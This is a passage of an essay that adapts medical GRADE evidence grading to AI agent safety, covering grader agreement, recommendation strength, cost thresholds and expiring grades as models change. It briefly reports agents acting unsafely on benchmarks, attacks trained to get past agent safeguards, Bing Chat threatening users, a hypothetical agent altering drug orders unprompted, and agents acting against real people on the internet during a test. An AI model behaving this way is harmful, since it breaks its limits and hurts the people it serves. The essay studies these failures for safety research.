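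Language models can handle evidence that doesn't fit a questionnaire. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) tested a system of AI agents on 12 sets of evidence from British eye-care guidelines. With a senior specialist able to correct it, the system matched the guidelines' certainty ratings 86 per cent of the time. A fully automated version matched them 69 per cent of the time, but it also lacked the extra agents that cross-checked each step, so the difference isn't entirely due to the specialist. Neither percentage is adjusted for chance agreement, and a rating that matches the published guideline could still be wrong.

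The cross-checking also missed errors that both AI agents made. The system called in a human when the two agents extracted different data from a study. About 2 per cent of extractions were wrong, and all of these were numbers that both agents had left out, so the system did not warn anyone.

A single model's judgments can also be inconsistent. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a model appraised the same medical reviews 60 times and gave consistent answers on 18 of 27 questions. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models' stated preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points. The best model matched human preferences on 60 per cent of pairs.

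A panel on agent safety can still make good use of AI graders. Running one model many times is cheap and shows how much its answers vary, but doesn't reveal mistakes it makes every time. To find those, the panel needs models from different developers and a sample of ratings by people who haven't seen the models' answers. AI graders are probably most useful for checking whether a human grader has followed the panel's own rules.

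### Do high grades last longer?

Graders could always agree and still give grades that don't reflect the strength of the evidence. If the grades do reflect it, highly graded findings should change less than low-graded ones as new studies appear.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested whether grades hold up as studies accumulate. They took 37 reports from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical treatments, in which the evidence had eventually received a high grade. They then reconstructed the evidence available at earlier stages, when fewer studies existed. Pairs of professional reviewers graded the resulting 160 bodies of evidence using the US agency's version of GRADE. The reliability of their grades was 0.56.

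People who write and use medical reviews had expected, when surveyed, that at least 86 per cent of high-grade estimates and at most 33 per cent of lowest-grade estimates would remain stable. Between 71 and 76 per cent of the high-grade estimates did, depending on how stability was defined. Under the strictest definition, 54 per cent of the lowest-grade estimates also remained stable. Only the moderate grade performed as expected.

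The researchers summarised this with a C-index, which is the chance that an estimate that remained stable had a higher grade than one that changed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

This is a poor result, but the study's design made it hard for the grades to perform well. The sample included only topics that eventually earned a high grade, so it left out treatments that looked promising early but never gained good evidence. A low grade would have been a useful warning in those cases. The disappointing figure for high grades also rests on only 17 bodies of evidence. Twelve of them were stable, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 90 per cent. Still, Gartlehner and colleagues had no obvious reason to want this result, since some of them belonged to the GRADE Working Group or had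 helped write the guidance they were testing.

In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024) avoided this selection problem by comparing 150 Cochrane reviews, whatever their original grade, with their later updates.

| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
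| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty estimates also changed less, typically by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the other grades, but there was no clear order among moderate, low and very low evidence. The number of problems reviewers had recorded predicted whether a result would change more accurately than the grade did. The share of unchanged results fell from 93 per cent with no problems to 75, 68 and 62 per cent with one, two and three.

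A finding can stay the same across updates without being right. An updated review normally includes the old trials, so a small update can't change much. When a tiny study finds no significant effect, the next one often finds none either, which makes very weak evidence look stable. New studies may also repeat the flaw in the old ones, as the observational studies of hormone therapy did for years. These problems probably make the lower grades look better than they should.

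The two studies suggest that the difference between high certainty and the lower ratings is worth taking seriously, at least in medicine. They give little reason to put much weight on the difference between "low" and "very low". Most evidence about agents falls in those two categories, so a developer choosing between two safeguards should read the reasons for each rating rather than pick the safeguard rated one level higher.

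Nobody has yet shown that AgentStripes levels predict anything either, but Naik and colleagues have specified how they would test this. One test would compare agents that have similar scores but differ in whether they meet the scale's safety requirements. If the levels are valid, the agents that fail the requirements will break more rules under attack. The researchers set 10 percentage points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter, which makes it possible for the scale to fail the test.

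A panel could test its own grades as Gartlehner and colleagues did. It would give graders only the studies of a safeguard published before a certain date, then check whether the findings held up in later studies on similar agents. This takes little work because the later studies already exist, but the graders must not have read them.

### What helps graders agree

Written triggers have fairly good support. They explain much of the agreement among users of the questionnaire that Llewellyn and colleagues tested, and Hartling and colleagues found it critical to set the smallest important effect for each outcome before grading. A panel grading agent safety evidence should also decide beforehand when a simulated environment lowers the grade by a level and what separates "low" from "very low". Graders who follow the same triggers can still all make the same mistake, such as the double deduction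 built into the triggers Dantas and colleagues wrote.

Practice on shared examples also seems worthwhile. After two exercises, the students in the test by Mustafa and colleagues did nearly as well as GRADE's own experts. The test had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of the training from that of the rules. Still, two or three practice cases take little time and show which triggers people interpret differently.

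Adding graders works best when they already agree moderately. If a single grader's reliability is 0.5, averaging three gives 0.75. If it is 0.2, averaging three gives only 0.43, and it would take 16 to reach 0.8. A panel with poor agreement should therefore rewrite its rules before recruiting more graders. Shared mistakes reduce the gain, as they do with surveyed experts, so three copies of one AI model may be little more reliable than one.

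The evidence that discussion makes grades more reliable is mixed. Mustafa and colleagues found no gain in reliability when pairs agreed on a joint rating. In the agency's test, agreement on overall grades rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 after pairs settled their differences, although agreement on the precision of trials rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Discussion is still worth having because it catches misreadings, but graders should record their own ratings first, and the panel should keep those ratings.

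No study here tested whether publishing reasons and dissents makes graders agree more. One reason to publish them is that some disagreement will remain whatever a panel does, as Berkman and colleagues concluded, and readers can judge it only if they can see it. Another is that, in the Cochrane updates, the record of problems predicted stability better than the grade did. For a claim about checkers in customer service, a panel might write: "Very low (two graders of three). The third rated it low, because the simulated customers made the same requests as real ones." A company whose own customers make similar requests might reasonably side with the third grader.

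## Deciding how firmly to recommend

A company that reads "very low (two graders of three)" beside the advice to use a checker still has to decide whether to buy one. When a panel decides how firmly to recommend a checker, it should also consider what the checker costs, how much work it delays and the severity of the accidents it might prevent.

### From evidence to a decision

For this step, GRADE panels use the evidence-to-decision framework, a form on which they record a judgment about each of several criteria, the research behind it and any assumptions. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for people who decide on behalf of a whole population, such as health ministries. It suits AI agents because a company's choice of safeguards also affects customers and suppliers who have no say in it. The table applies the criteria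 to a rule that a person must approve every payment an agent makes.

| Criterion | What the panel would ask |
|---|---|
| Priority | How many companies let agents make payments, and how much do they lose? |
| Balance of effects | Do the wrong payments avoided outweigh the late ones? |
| Certainty | How good is the evidence for both effects? |
| Values | How many late payments would a company accept to avoid one fraudulent one? |
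| Resources | How many hours will approvers spend on this? |
| Equity | Will small suppliers suffer most from late payment? |
| Acceptability | Will staff and suppliers put up with the rule? |
| Feasibility | Who approves payments at three in the morning? |

When the advice is for an individual patient, Guyatt treats the balance of effects, certainty, and values as primary, and costs, feasibility, acceptability, and equity as secondary. The secondary factors matter most when a panel takes a population's perspective. Panels making recommendations about AI agents will usually need to consider all seven factors.

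Panels can easily leave their values unstated, yet those values can reverse the advice. In the fourteenth paper of the *GRADE Guidelines* series, Andrews and colleagues describe two panels that used the same trial of aspirin and a more expensive drug, clopidogrel. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the panel on narrowed arteries recommended aspirin because it put a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because each panel stated its values. Some panels also express their values in numbers. One on blood clots assumed that a typical patient would consider a stroke as bad as three serious bleeds in the gut. A panel on agents could similarly say that it counts one leaked customer file as equal to 200 abandoned tasks, so that a company that would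 choose 20 instead knows to read the advice differently.

### What the two strengths ask of people

A doctor who receives a strong recommendation can spend less time discussing whether to follow it and more time overcoming obstacles to doing so. A conditional recommendation calls for a longer conversation, because the right choice depends on the patient. Policy makers can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations, and even use it to measure the quality of care. A conditional one needs debate first, and differences in practice may be reasonable.

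A developer should follow a strong recommendation about agents unless it has an unusual reason not to, and an auditor could fairly check whether the developer followed it. With a conditional recommendation, an auditor should check only that the developer considered the measure properly. Moberg and colleagues want panels to state the conditions that favour following the advice. "Consider human approval of payments" is therefore incomplete. Adding "if the agent can pay new suppliers" gives the developer a condition to check.

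Neither strength reflects how urgent a measure is. A British panel recommended a particular metal nail for some hip fractures but gave the advice low priority because most hospitals already used the nail.

When a measure looks promising but has real drawbacks and too little evidence behind it, a panel can recommend using it only in research. *GRADE Guidelines* reserves this for cases in which further studies could greatly reduce the uncertainty and would be worth their cost. Monitors that read a model's internal activity might qualify. Officials have to make decisions and not just recommendations, so they have further options. Moberg and colleagues list these: running a pilot, adopting the measure and evaluating its effects, adopting it only in some places, or postponing the decision.

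### Strong advice on weak evidence

The fifteenth paper of the *GRADE Guidelines* series describes five situations in which a strong recommendation may be justified despite low or very low certainty. The medical examples below come from GRADE's developers, and the agent examples are invented.

| Situation | Medical example | Possible agent case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible benefit in a life-threatening emergency | Give oseltamivir to patients with avian flu | A hospital's agent starts changing drug orders without instructions, and staff can enter orders by hand. Cut off its access before investigating. |
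| Uncertain benefit, certain harm or cost | Don't screen people for cancer with whole-body scans | Don't make a person approve every file that a low-risk agent reads. |
| Benefits that seem similar, one option clearly safer or cheaper | Treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before trying radiotherapy or surgery | An agent seems to answer billing questions equally well from a read-only copy of the accounts. Don't give it the live database. |
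| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly more harmful | Avoid certain blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy | Two email tools do equally well in thorough tests, but incident reports link one to leaked messages. Use the other. |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Letting a maintenance agent delete backups would save staff a little time. Don't allow it. |

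In all five cases, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. For example, if someone showed that agents never delete backups by mistake, the companies that followed the advice would have lost a few hours of staff time.

Panels on AI will be most tempted to overuse catastrophic harm as grounds for a strong recommendation on weak evidence, because almost anyone can imagine a disaster involving an agent. The testosterone panel had some evidence, though weak, linking the hormone to prostate cancer, and it advised against the hormone only for men who had the disease or showed possible signs of it. It also knew what those men would give up, because good evidence showed that the benefits were modest. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a later table that Guyatt supplied to the guideline-writing platform, accepts any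 level of certainty about the benefits. The older version, which requires good evidence about the benefits, is safer for agents. Without that requirement, a panel could strongly oppose almost any access by describing a bad enough accident, without considering what the access was good for.

Three of the five situations support advice against something, but much of the guidance on agents is to add something. A panel could try to get around this by rewording "add a checker" as "don't run an agent without a checker". It would then need at least some evidence that running an agent without a checker leads to catastrophe, and good evidence that leaving the checker out has only modest advantages.

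### How often panels go further

Panels give strong advice on weak evidence far more often than these situations allow. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), by Alexander and colleagues, covers 43 guidelines that used GRADE. Of their 456 recommendations, 289 were strong, and 160 of those rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016), by Alexander, Brito and colleagues, examines those 160. Only 25 fitted one of the five situations, and 73 should have been conditional. Another 29 were good practice statements, which need no grade, and in the remaining 33 the panel had rated the evidence too low.

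*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examines guidelines from the American heart associations and the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which label some recommendations "consensus based" and the rest "evidence based". When the heart associations had only low-quality evidence, 58 per cent of their consensus-based recommendations were strong, compared with 38 per cent of their evidence-based ones. Yao and colleagues suspect that panels feel free to be less disciplined when they label a recommendation consensus based.

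In Ireland, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, found a much better fit with the five situations.

| Guidelines | Strong recommendations on low or very low certainty | Fitted one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | 160 | 25 (16%) |
| American heart associations | 232 | 26 (11%) |
| American Society of Clinical Oncology | 122 | 40 (33%) |
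| Irish national guidelines | 78 | 55 or 57 (the paper gives both), about 70% |

Half of the Irish guidelines dealt with emergencies, where the life-threatening situation often applies. None of them cited any of the five situations, so the auditors had to work out afterwards which ones applied, and their matches don't show that the panels had reasoned that way. A panel on agents should name the situation it relies on in the recommendation.

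The American figures probably overstate the problem. Yao and colleagues counted every strong recommendation outside the five situations as inappropriate and didn't look for good practice statements. One of their examples is the advice to calculate a patient's risks before heart valve surgery and discuss them with the patient, though hardly anyone would advise the opposite.

Their comparison with the World Health Organization has a related problem. They report that 24 per cent of its recommendations on weak evidence were inappropriate, against 31 per cent of the heart associations' evidence-based ones. But the 24 per cent counts only the 73 recommendations that should have been conditional, while the heart associations' figure counts everything outside the five situations. Counted the same way, the World Health Organization's figure would be 135 of 302, or 45 per cent.

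Panels may recommend a treatment more firmly than the evidence supports because they are convinced it works, because health ministries want firm advice, or because they fear that doctors will ignore conditional recommendations. That fear has some basis, since Chong and colleagues cite research showing that countries adopt the World Health Organization's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But UpToDate, an electronic reference for doctors, shows that restraint is possible. Only 8 per cent of its 4,335 recommendations on low-quality evidence were strong.

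### Where the decision turns

A small calculation can show whether weak evidence leaves room for firm advice. Suppose a precaution costs a company 1 unit a year and reliably prevents an accident that would cost 1,000 units. Experts put the yearly chance of the accident, *p*, somewhere between 0.01 and 1 per cent. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 1,000 × *p*, which is anything from 0.1 to 10 units. The precaution is worth its cost when

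$$1000 \times p > 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.1\%$$

This break-even chance lies inside the experts' range, so two people who accept the same range can still disagree about the precaution.

The precaution is still the better choice on average. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average chance is about 0.5 per cent and the expected loss is about 5 units. Someone unsure by a factor of 100 might instead think the true value is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent as between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The average is then about 0.2 per cent, because the high values raise it, and the expected loss is still about 2 units. Wrongly going without the precaution is also the larger mistake, since it could lose 9 units in expectation, while taking the precaution unnecessarily wastes at most 0.9.

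The advice should still be conditional, because whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on where in the range the true chance lies, and companies differ. A company whose worst accident would cost only 100 units breaks even at a 1 per cent chance, the top of the range, and could sensibly decline the precaution. But if the precaution cost 0.05 units, the break-even chance for a 1,000-unit accident would be 0.005 per cent, below the whole range. The panel could then recommend it strongly to companies facing such accidents, without knowing the true chance any better.

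Real precautions are rarely this clean. They delay useful work, they stop only some accidents, and people who trust them may become careless. If a precaution stops a share *e* of accidents, but carelessness raises the number of potential accidents by a share *r*, the net share it prevents is

$$1-(1-e)(1+r)$$

The break-even chance is the precaution's total cost divided by 1,000 times this share.

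| Precaution | Total cost | Net share prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Also delays work worth 3 units | 4 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Stops only half of accidents | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Stops half, and carelessness adds half as many again | 1 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Stops half, with both the delay and the carelessness | 4 | 25% | 1.6% |

If the delay is the only problem, the decision depends on how likely the experts think each value in the range is, since an expected loss of 5 units justifies a cost of 4 and an expected loss of 2 doesn't. If both problems apply, the precaution isn't worth taking anywhere in the range. If carelessness doubled the number of potential accidents, a precaution that stopped half of them would leave the number of accidents unchanged, however little it cost.

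The panel also has to say whose losses it is counting. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a 1,000-unit loss. For everyone together, it breaks even if the probability of the loss is 0.1 per cent. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss, leaving the rest to its customers, breaks even at 1 per cent, so it might turn down a precaution that is well worth taking for everyone together. The panel should also check the basis for the loss estimate as well as the probability, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by naming a large enough loss.

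### How much evidence AI policy should wait for

Governments face a larger version of this choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the dilemma but takes no position on particular policies.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote in a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". This argument is strongest for rules that are expensive and hard to reverse, because a mistaken rule can then do damage for years. Bommasani and a slightly larger group returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites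 the *Science* article along with GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework, so medical methods have started to reach this debate.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies control much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Past experience can also mislead when a disaster has no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. By the calculation for clean test runs, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

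Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". They note that the 2024 essay didn't disclose that five of its authors had industry ties. Those ties are a good reason to read the essay carefully, though they don't make its argument wrong.

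Their best argument rests on the difference between rules about what developers may do and rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it makes a reporting rule more urgent, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. They list 15 measures of this kind.

Someone who favours a high bar can fairly answer that the historical cases are selective. The warnings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all proved right, and a fair test would also include warnings that proved false. Reporting rules also have downsides. Casper and colleagues call the harm from making some companies register unnecessarily "practically negligible", but they give no measurement. They answer complaints about burdens by noting that major developers have already promised to do the most demanding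 items on their list. They also consider the objection that reports could lead to stricter rules later. They argue that this would happen only because the information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, raise a more basic objection. They think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from a future, far more capable AI, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They may be right that nobody can produce a good number. But a government that declines a precaution because of its cost is still acting as if the probability were below the break-even point, and people can ask it why.

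The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 essay also calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in them. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing restrictions on what developers do. They make the better case on compulsory reporting, because it is fairly cheap and would help to settle other questions. Bommasani and colleagues are more convincing about restrictions that are hard to undo, unless the evidence fits one of GRADE's five situations. As a middle course, a government could try a restriction in one industry for a year and compare the losses there with those in other industries.

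### Two ways to misuse a grade

A measure's low grade is not enough reason to reject it, as opponents may claim, because the evidence that it is safe to do nothing may be just as weak. For example, nobody has high-certainty evidence that companies can safely run payment agents without human approval. *GRADE Guidelines* encourages panels to make a recommendation even when certainty is low, because doctors have to treat their patients anyway and will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as the panel did. Such recommendations will normally be conditional.

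Supporters may make the opposite mistake and let the urgency of a problem raise the evidence grade. The panel that recommended oseltamivir for avian flu avoided this. It rated the evidence very low because it had only small case series, laboratory research and studies of seasonal flu. It still made a strong recommendation, partly because the disease was so severe, and noted that "the cost is not high for treatment of sporadic cases". If the panel had called the evidence "moderate" because patients were dying, doctors would have had the same advice, but researchers would have had less reason to test the drug.

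The audits of strong recommendations covered only those whose evidence the panels themselves had rated low or very low, so they can't show how often panels inflate their grades. To catch an inflated grade, someone has to rate the evidence again without knowing what the panel wanted to recommend. A panel on AI agents can reduce the risk of inflation in a similar way, by having its graders finish before anyone discusses how urgent the problem is.

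## Keeping grades current as agents change

Finishing the ratings before anyone discusses urgency keeps the panel's hopes from influencing a grade, but the grade can still become outdated, even if every study behind it was sound. A grade describes evidence about particular agents, and companies replace their agents more often than most panels meet.

### How a sound grade expires

The most obvious reason a grade goes out of date is the release of a new model. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely agents plan long computer tasks, covered three generations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In one group of scenarios, the safe share of runs rose from 39.0 per cent for version 3.5 to 69.5 per cent for version 4 and 95.8 per cent for version 4.5. In the other group, it rose from 30.9 to 35.3 to 58.6 per cent. A panel that applied the oldest result to the newest model would have understated the safe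 share by 57 percentage points in one group and 28 in the other.

A grade can become outdated even when the agent stays the same, because attacks can improve. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack agents and another to resist it. An early version of the attacker succeeded 56 per cent of the time against an unmodified agent built on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, and the final version succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The attacker's success rate against GPT-5, which it hadn't trained against, rose from 12.3 to 22.5 per cent.

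The way people use an agent also affects whether its grade still holds. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave agents up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, acted safely 6 per cent of the time when the harmful request came first and 58 per cent of the time after 20 tasks. A grade based on one kind of session may be badly wrong for the other. An agent that gains a payment tool can also cause losses that earlier tests didn't measure.

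### What happened to the 60 per cent claim

Dantas and colleagues gave moderate certainty to the claim that no agent scores above 60 per cent for safety on comprehensive benchmarks. They searched for studies in May 2026 and looked for a few more until 30 August. The only evidence for the claim was the December 2024 test of 16 agents on Agent-SafetyBench, in which Claude-3-Opus had the highest score, 59.8 per cent, and the average was 38.5 per cent.

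The claim was fragile from the start, because sampling error with 2,000 cases is about 2 points either way, and Claude-3-Opus might well have passed 60 on a different set of similar cases. Zhang and colleagues also tested a prompt that described common failures. They reported that Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which had scored 59.4 without the prompt, stayed below 70 per cent with it, which suggests that its score rose above 60.

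Later studies tested other models on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues reported attack success instead of safety. *RUBAS* (2026), another study of safety training, defines attack success as 100 minus the safety score. The table is based on the assumption that Wang and colleagues used the same definition.

| Study | Agent | Safety score | Effect on ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, December 2024 | Best of 16 | 59.8% | Not applicable |
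| Sun and colleagues, June 2026 | Best of seven open-weight models, at the start of a session | 54% | Not applicable |
| Sun and colleagues, June 2026 | Best of the seven after 20 ordinary tasks | 59% | Little change |
| Sun and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3-4B after safety training | 64.5% | Accuracy fell from 64% to 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3-8B before safety training | 50.9% | Not applicable |
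| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3-8B after safety training | 82.2% | Accuracy stayed at 66% |

The 64.5 per cent figure isn't much of an achievement, because that agent had largely stopped using its tools. The 82.2 per cent figure is more impressive, because the trained agent used tools about as accurately as before on one test and did better on two others.

Comparisons between these studies are rough. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.9 per cent in 2024 and about 27 per cent when Sun and colleagues tested it, so differences in set-up can change a score by several points. The benchmark's automatic scorer may also have become less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 records from two 2024 models, and it agreed with human labels on 91.5 per cent of 200 records from a third. That doesn't establish how accurate it is on agents trained in 2026. Still, 82 is far enough above 60 that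 modest errors wouldn't make the claim true.

These later scores all come from open-weight models. Sun and colleagues left out commercial models because of cost and because developers' filters would have obscured how the models themselves behaved. Some commercial agents now do well on other tests. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 16.9 per cent of cases, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that attacks on the same model succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. But the best of 13 agents in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) completed only 35 per cent of the tasks without a safety violation.

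A panel can't convert any of these figures into an Agent-SafetyBench score. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means they are identical.

By August 2026, the claim therefore deserved a rating of very low, not moderate, when applied to agents in general. It lost one level for imprecision and two for indirectness, since every model tested was at least 20 months old. By October the claim was almost certainly false, because a single useful agent above 60 per cent is enough to refute it. A developer who believed it might have given up on safety training just as the training began to work. The panel should retire such a claim rather than lower its grade, because readers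 could take a lower grade to mean that the claim might still be true.

### Findings that outlast a model

The 2024 test also produced a finding that has held up, although the test's scores are out of date. Zhang and colleagues labelled each task by whether an agent could complete it safely, and most agents behaved less safely on tasks that had no safe route. Nearly two years later, *AURA-Eval* found the same gap in all 20 models it tested, none of which were in the 2024 test. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases that had a safe route and in 27 to 40 per cent of those that didn't.

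GRADE has no rule for model versions, so a panel has to write its own before it rates anything. This one is a reasonable start:

| Models tested | Deduction for indirectness |
|---|---|
| The version the advice covers | None for version |
| The version just before it, from the same developer | One level |
| Only older versions, where results have moved a lot between generations | Two levels |
| At least three generations from several developers, including a recent one, with the same direction of effect | None for a claim about direction, one for a claim about size |

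Under the last row, the age of the models would not lower the grade for the claim that agents behave worse when no safe route exists, but it would lower the grade for the claim that the gap is at least 20 points by one level. The requirement for a recent model matters because newer models may behave differently even after a long run of consistent results.

A panel also shouldn't assume that the next version will be safer. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* found that newer versions in some model families carried less risk, but the improvement varied between families. It also found no clear split between open and closed models, which counts against the explanation the SayDo robot tests suggested.

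Evidence about a safeguard's effect can go out of date, just as an agent's score can. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried did not help weak agents but helped stronger ones a little. A panel that had tested only the weak agents might have advised against the prompts, and that advice would have become outdated as agents improved.

### How old the tested models are

Some studies are already dated when they appear. The newest models in *LPS-Bench*, published in February 2026, were about three months old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks published in July, tested models from 2024 and 2025, all at least six months old. Qwen3-8B was about 18 months old when Wang and colleagues published their results. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a November study of defences against hidden instructions, used Qwen2.5-7B, which was 26 months old and had come last in the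 original Agent-SafetyBench test.

These examples are too few to give a typical lag, but they show that slow publication is only part of the problem. Researchers often choose small, old models because they can train them cheaply and inspect their internals. This makes sense for a study of methods, but a grader still has to lower the grade for the difference between the model studied and the one a company uses. Peer review can add delay. The version of Agent-SafetyBench that Zhang and colleagues submitted to a 2026 workshop still reported the same 16 agents.

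The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would increase more than ninefold in 26 months. Safety may not change at the same speed as ability, or even in the same direction, but the growth in ability shows how different the agents in a study may be from those on sale.

### How medicine keeps up

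Medical evidence ages more slowly than evidence about AI agents. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews in 2007 and estimated that half would need updating within 5.5 years because of important new evidence. For 23 per cent, that evidence appeared within two years, and for 7 per cent it already existed when the review was published. In a 2014 study of guideline recommendations, Laura Martínez García and colleagues found that about one in five was out of date after three years.

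The traditional way to keep guidelines current is to set a fixed review date. The US National Guideline Clearinghouse, a public database that closed in 2018, removed guidelines that nobody had reviewed for five years. A living systematic review instead adds new studies as they appear, and a living guideline lets a panel change one recommendation without reopening the others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australia's national taskforce searched for evidence daily and issued weekly updates.

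In January 2022, the panel for the World Health Organization's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs conditionally recommended the antibody sotrovimab for patients at high risk of hospitalisation, because a trial had shown a benefit. In September, without waiting for another trial, it strongly advised against the drug because laboratory studies suggested that sotrovimab was unlikely to work against the omicron variants then circulating. The first trial hadn't been wrong, but the virus had changed, much as the attacks on an agent can change. A panel on agents could likewise suspend a grade as soon as someone demonstrates an attack that gets past a safeguard.

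When a question is urgent, GRADE's developers advise panels to shorten the process without rating the evidence more leniently. A panel can narrow the question, rely on an existing review or search fewer databases, as long as it reports those shortcuts. The certainty rating may well be very low, as it was for oseltamivir.

Continuous updating needs permanent staff, so medical groups usually reserve it for questions that matter to current decisions, where certainty is low and new studies are likely to change the answer. Nearly every question about agents meets the last two conditions, so a panel will have to choose the questions that matter most to current decisions. The workload is considerable, as Dantas and colleagues spent ten days on their first search. A repeat search less than four months later enlarged their set of relevant studies by 29 per cent. Some of the additions may have been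 older studies they had missed, but an increase of that size is a good reason to search every three months.

Agent panels can rerun a test on a new model in days, while a new medical trial takes years. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, already runs something like a living review. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, its platform tracks models from 15 developers, and its first report covers the third quarter of 2025.

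Tests need updating too, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. To address this, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, tested 14 models on both its new prompts and the 2024 ones, using the same judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts, so readers can tell a harder test from a less safe model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, so the test can no longer show which of them is safer.

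### What to record with each grade

A grade needs a short record so that readers can tell whether it still applies. For the 60 per cent claim, it might have looked like this in August 2026:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No widely used agent scores above 60 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench |
| Certainty and date | Very low, 30 August 2026 |
| Model versions covered | 16 models from 2024, each with its full version name |
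| Test and scorer | The exact release of each |
| Set-up | One task per session, no added safety prompt |
| Last search | Full search 20–29 May 2026, partial search to 30 August |
| Expires | 28 February 2027 |
| Reopen early if | A useful agent scores above 60, someone finds a fault in the scorer, or a major developer releases a new model |

Exact versions matter because one name can cover quite different models. Two dated versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.113 and 0.368 on the same measure in *ActBench* (2026). *Evolution Under Fire* sets a good example for reporting test versions by identifying the release of Agent-SafetyBench it used.

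Six months is a sensible default lifetime for grades based on measurements of how a model behaves, though that figure is a judgment. A grade for a finding about ordinary software, such as whether a payment system refuses unlisted accounts, can last until someone changes the code. After the expiry date, the panel should mark the grade "expired" and leave the old rating visible. Changing it to "very low" would imply that someone had reassessed the evidence.

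The events that reopen a grade should be specific enough for an outsider to notice, much as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state what behaviour would invalidate a safety case. A new tool, a new kind of user, a published attack or a serious incident could each qualify. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That week, graders should have reopened any grade that relied on similar tests staying isolated.

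### The cost of changing advice

Each time the advice changes, companies have to write new rules, train staff and perhaps go through another audit. Suppose a change costs a company 3 units and prevents losses of 0.5 units a month, so that it pays for itself after six months. If the panel replaces the advice after four, the company has lost 1 unit by complying promptly, and next time it may decide to wait. Small companies suffer most because much of the cost is the same whatever their size.

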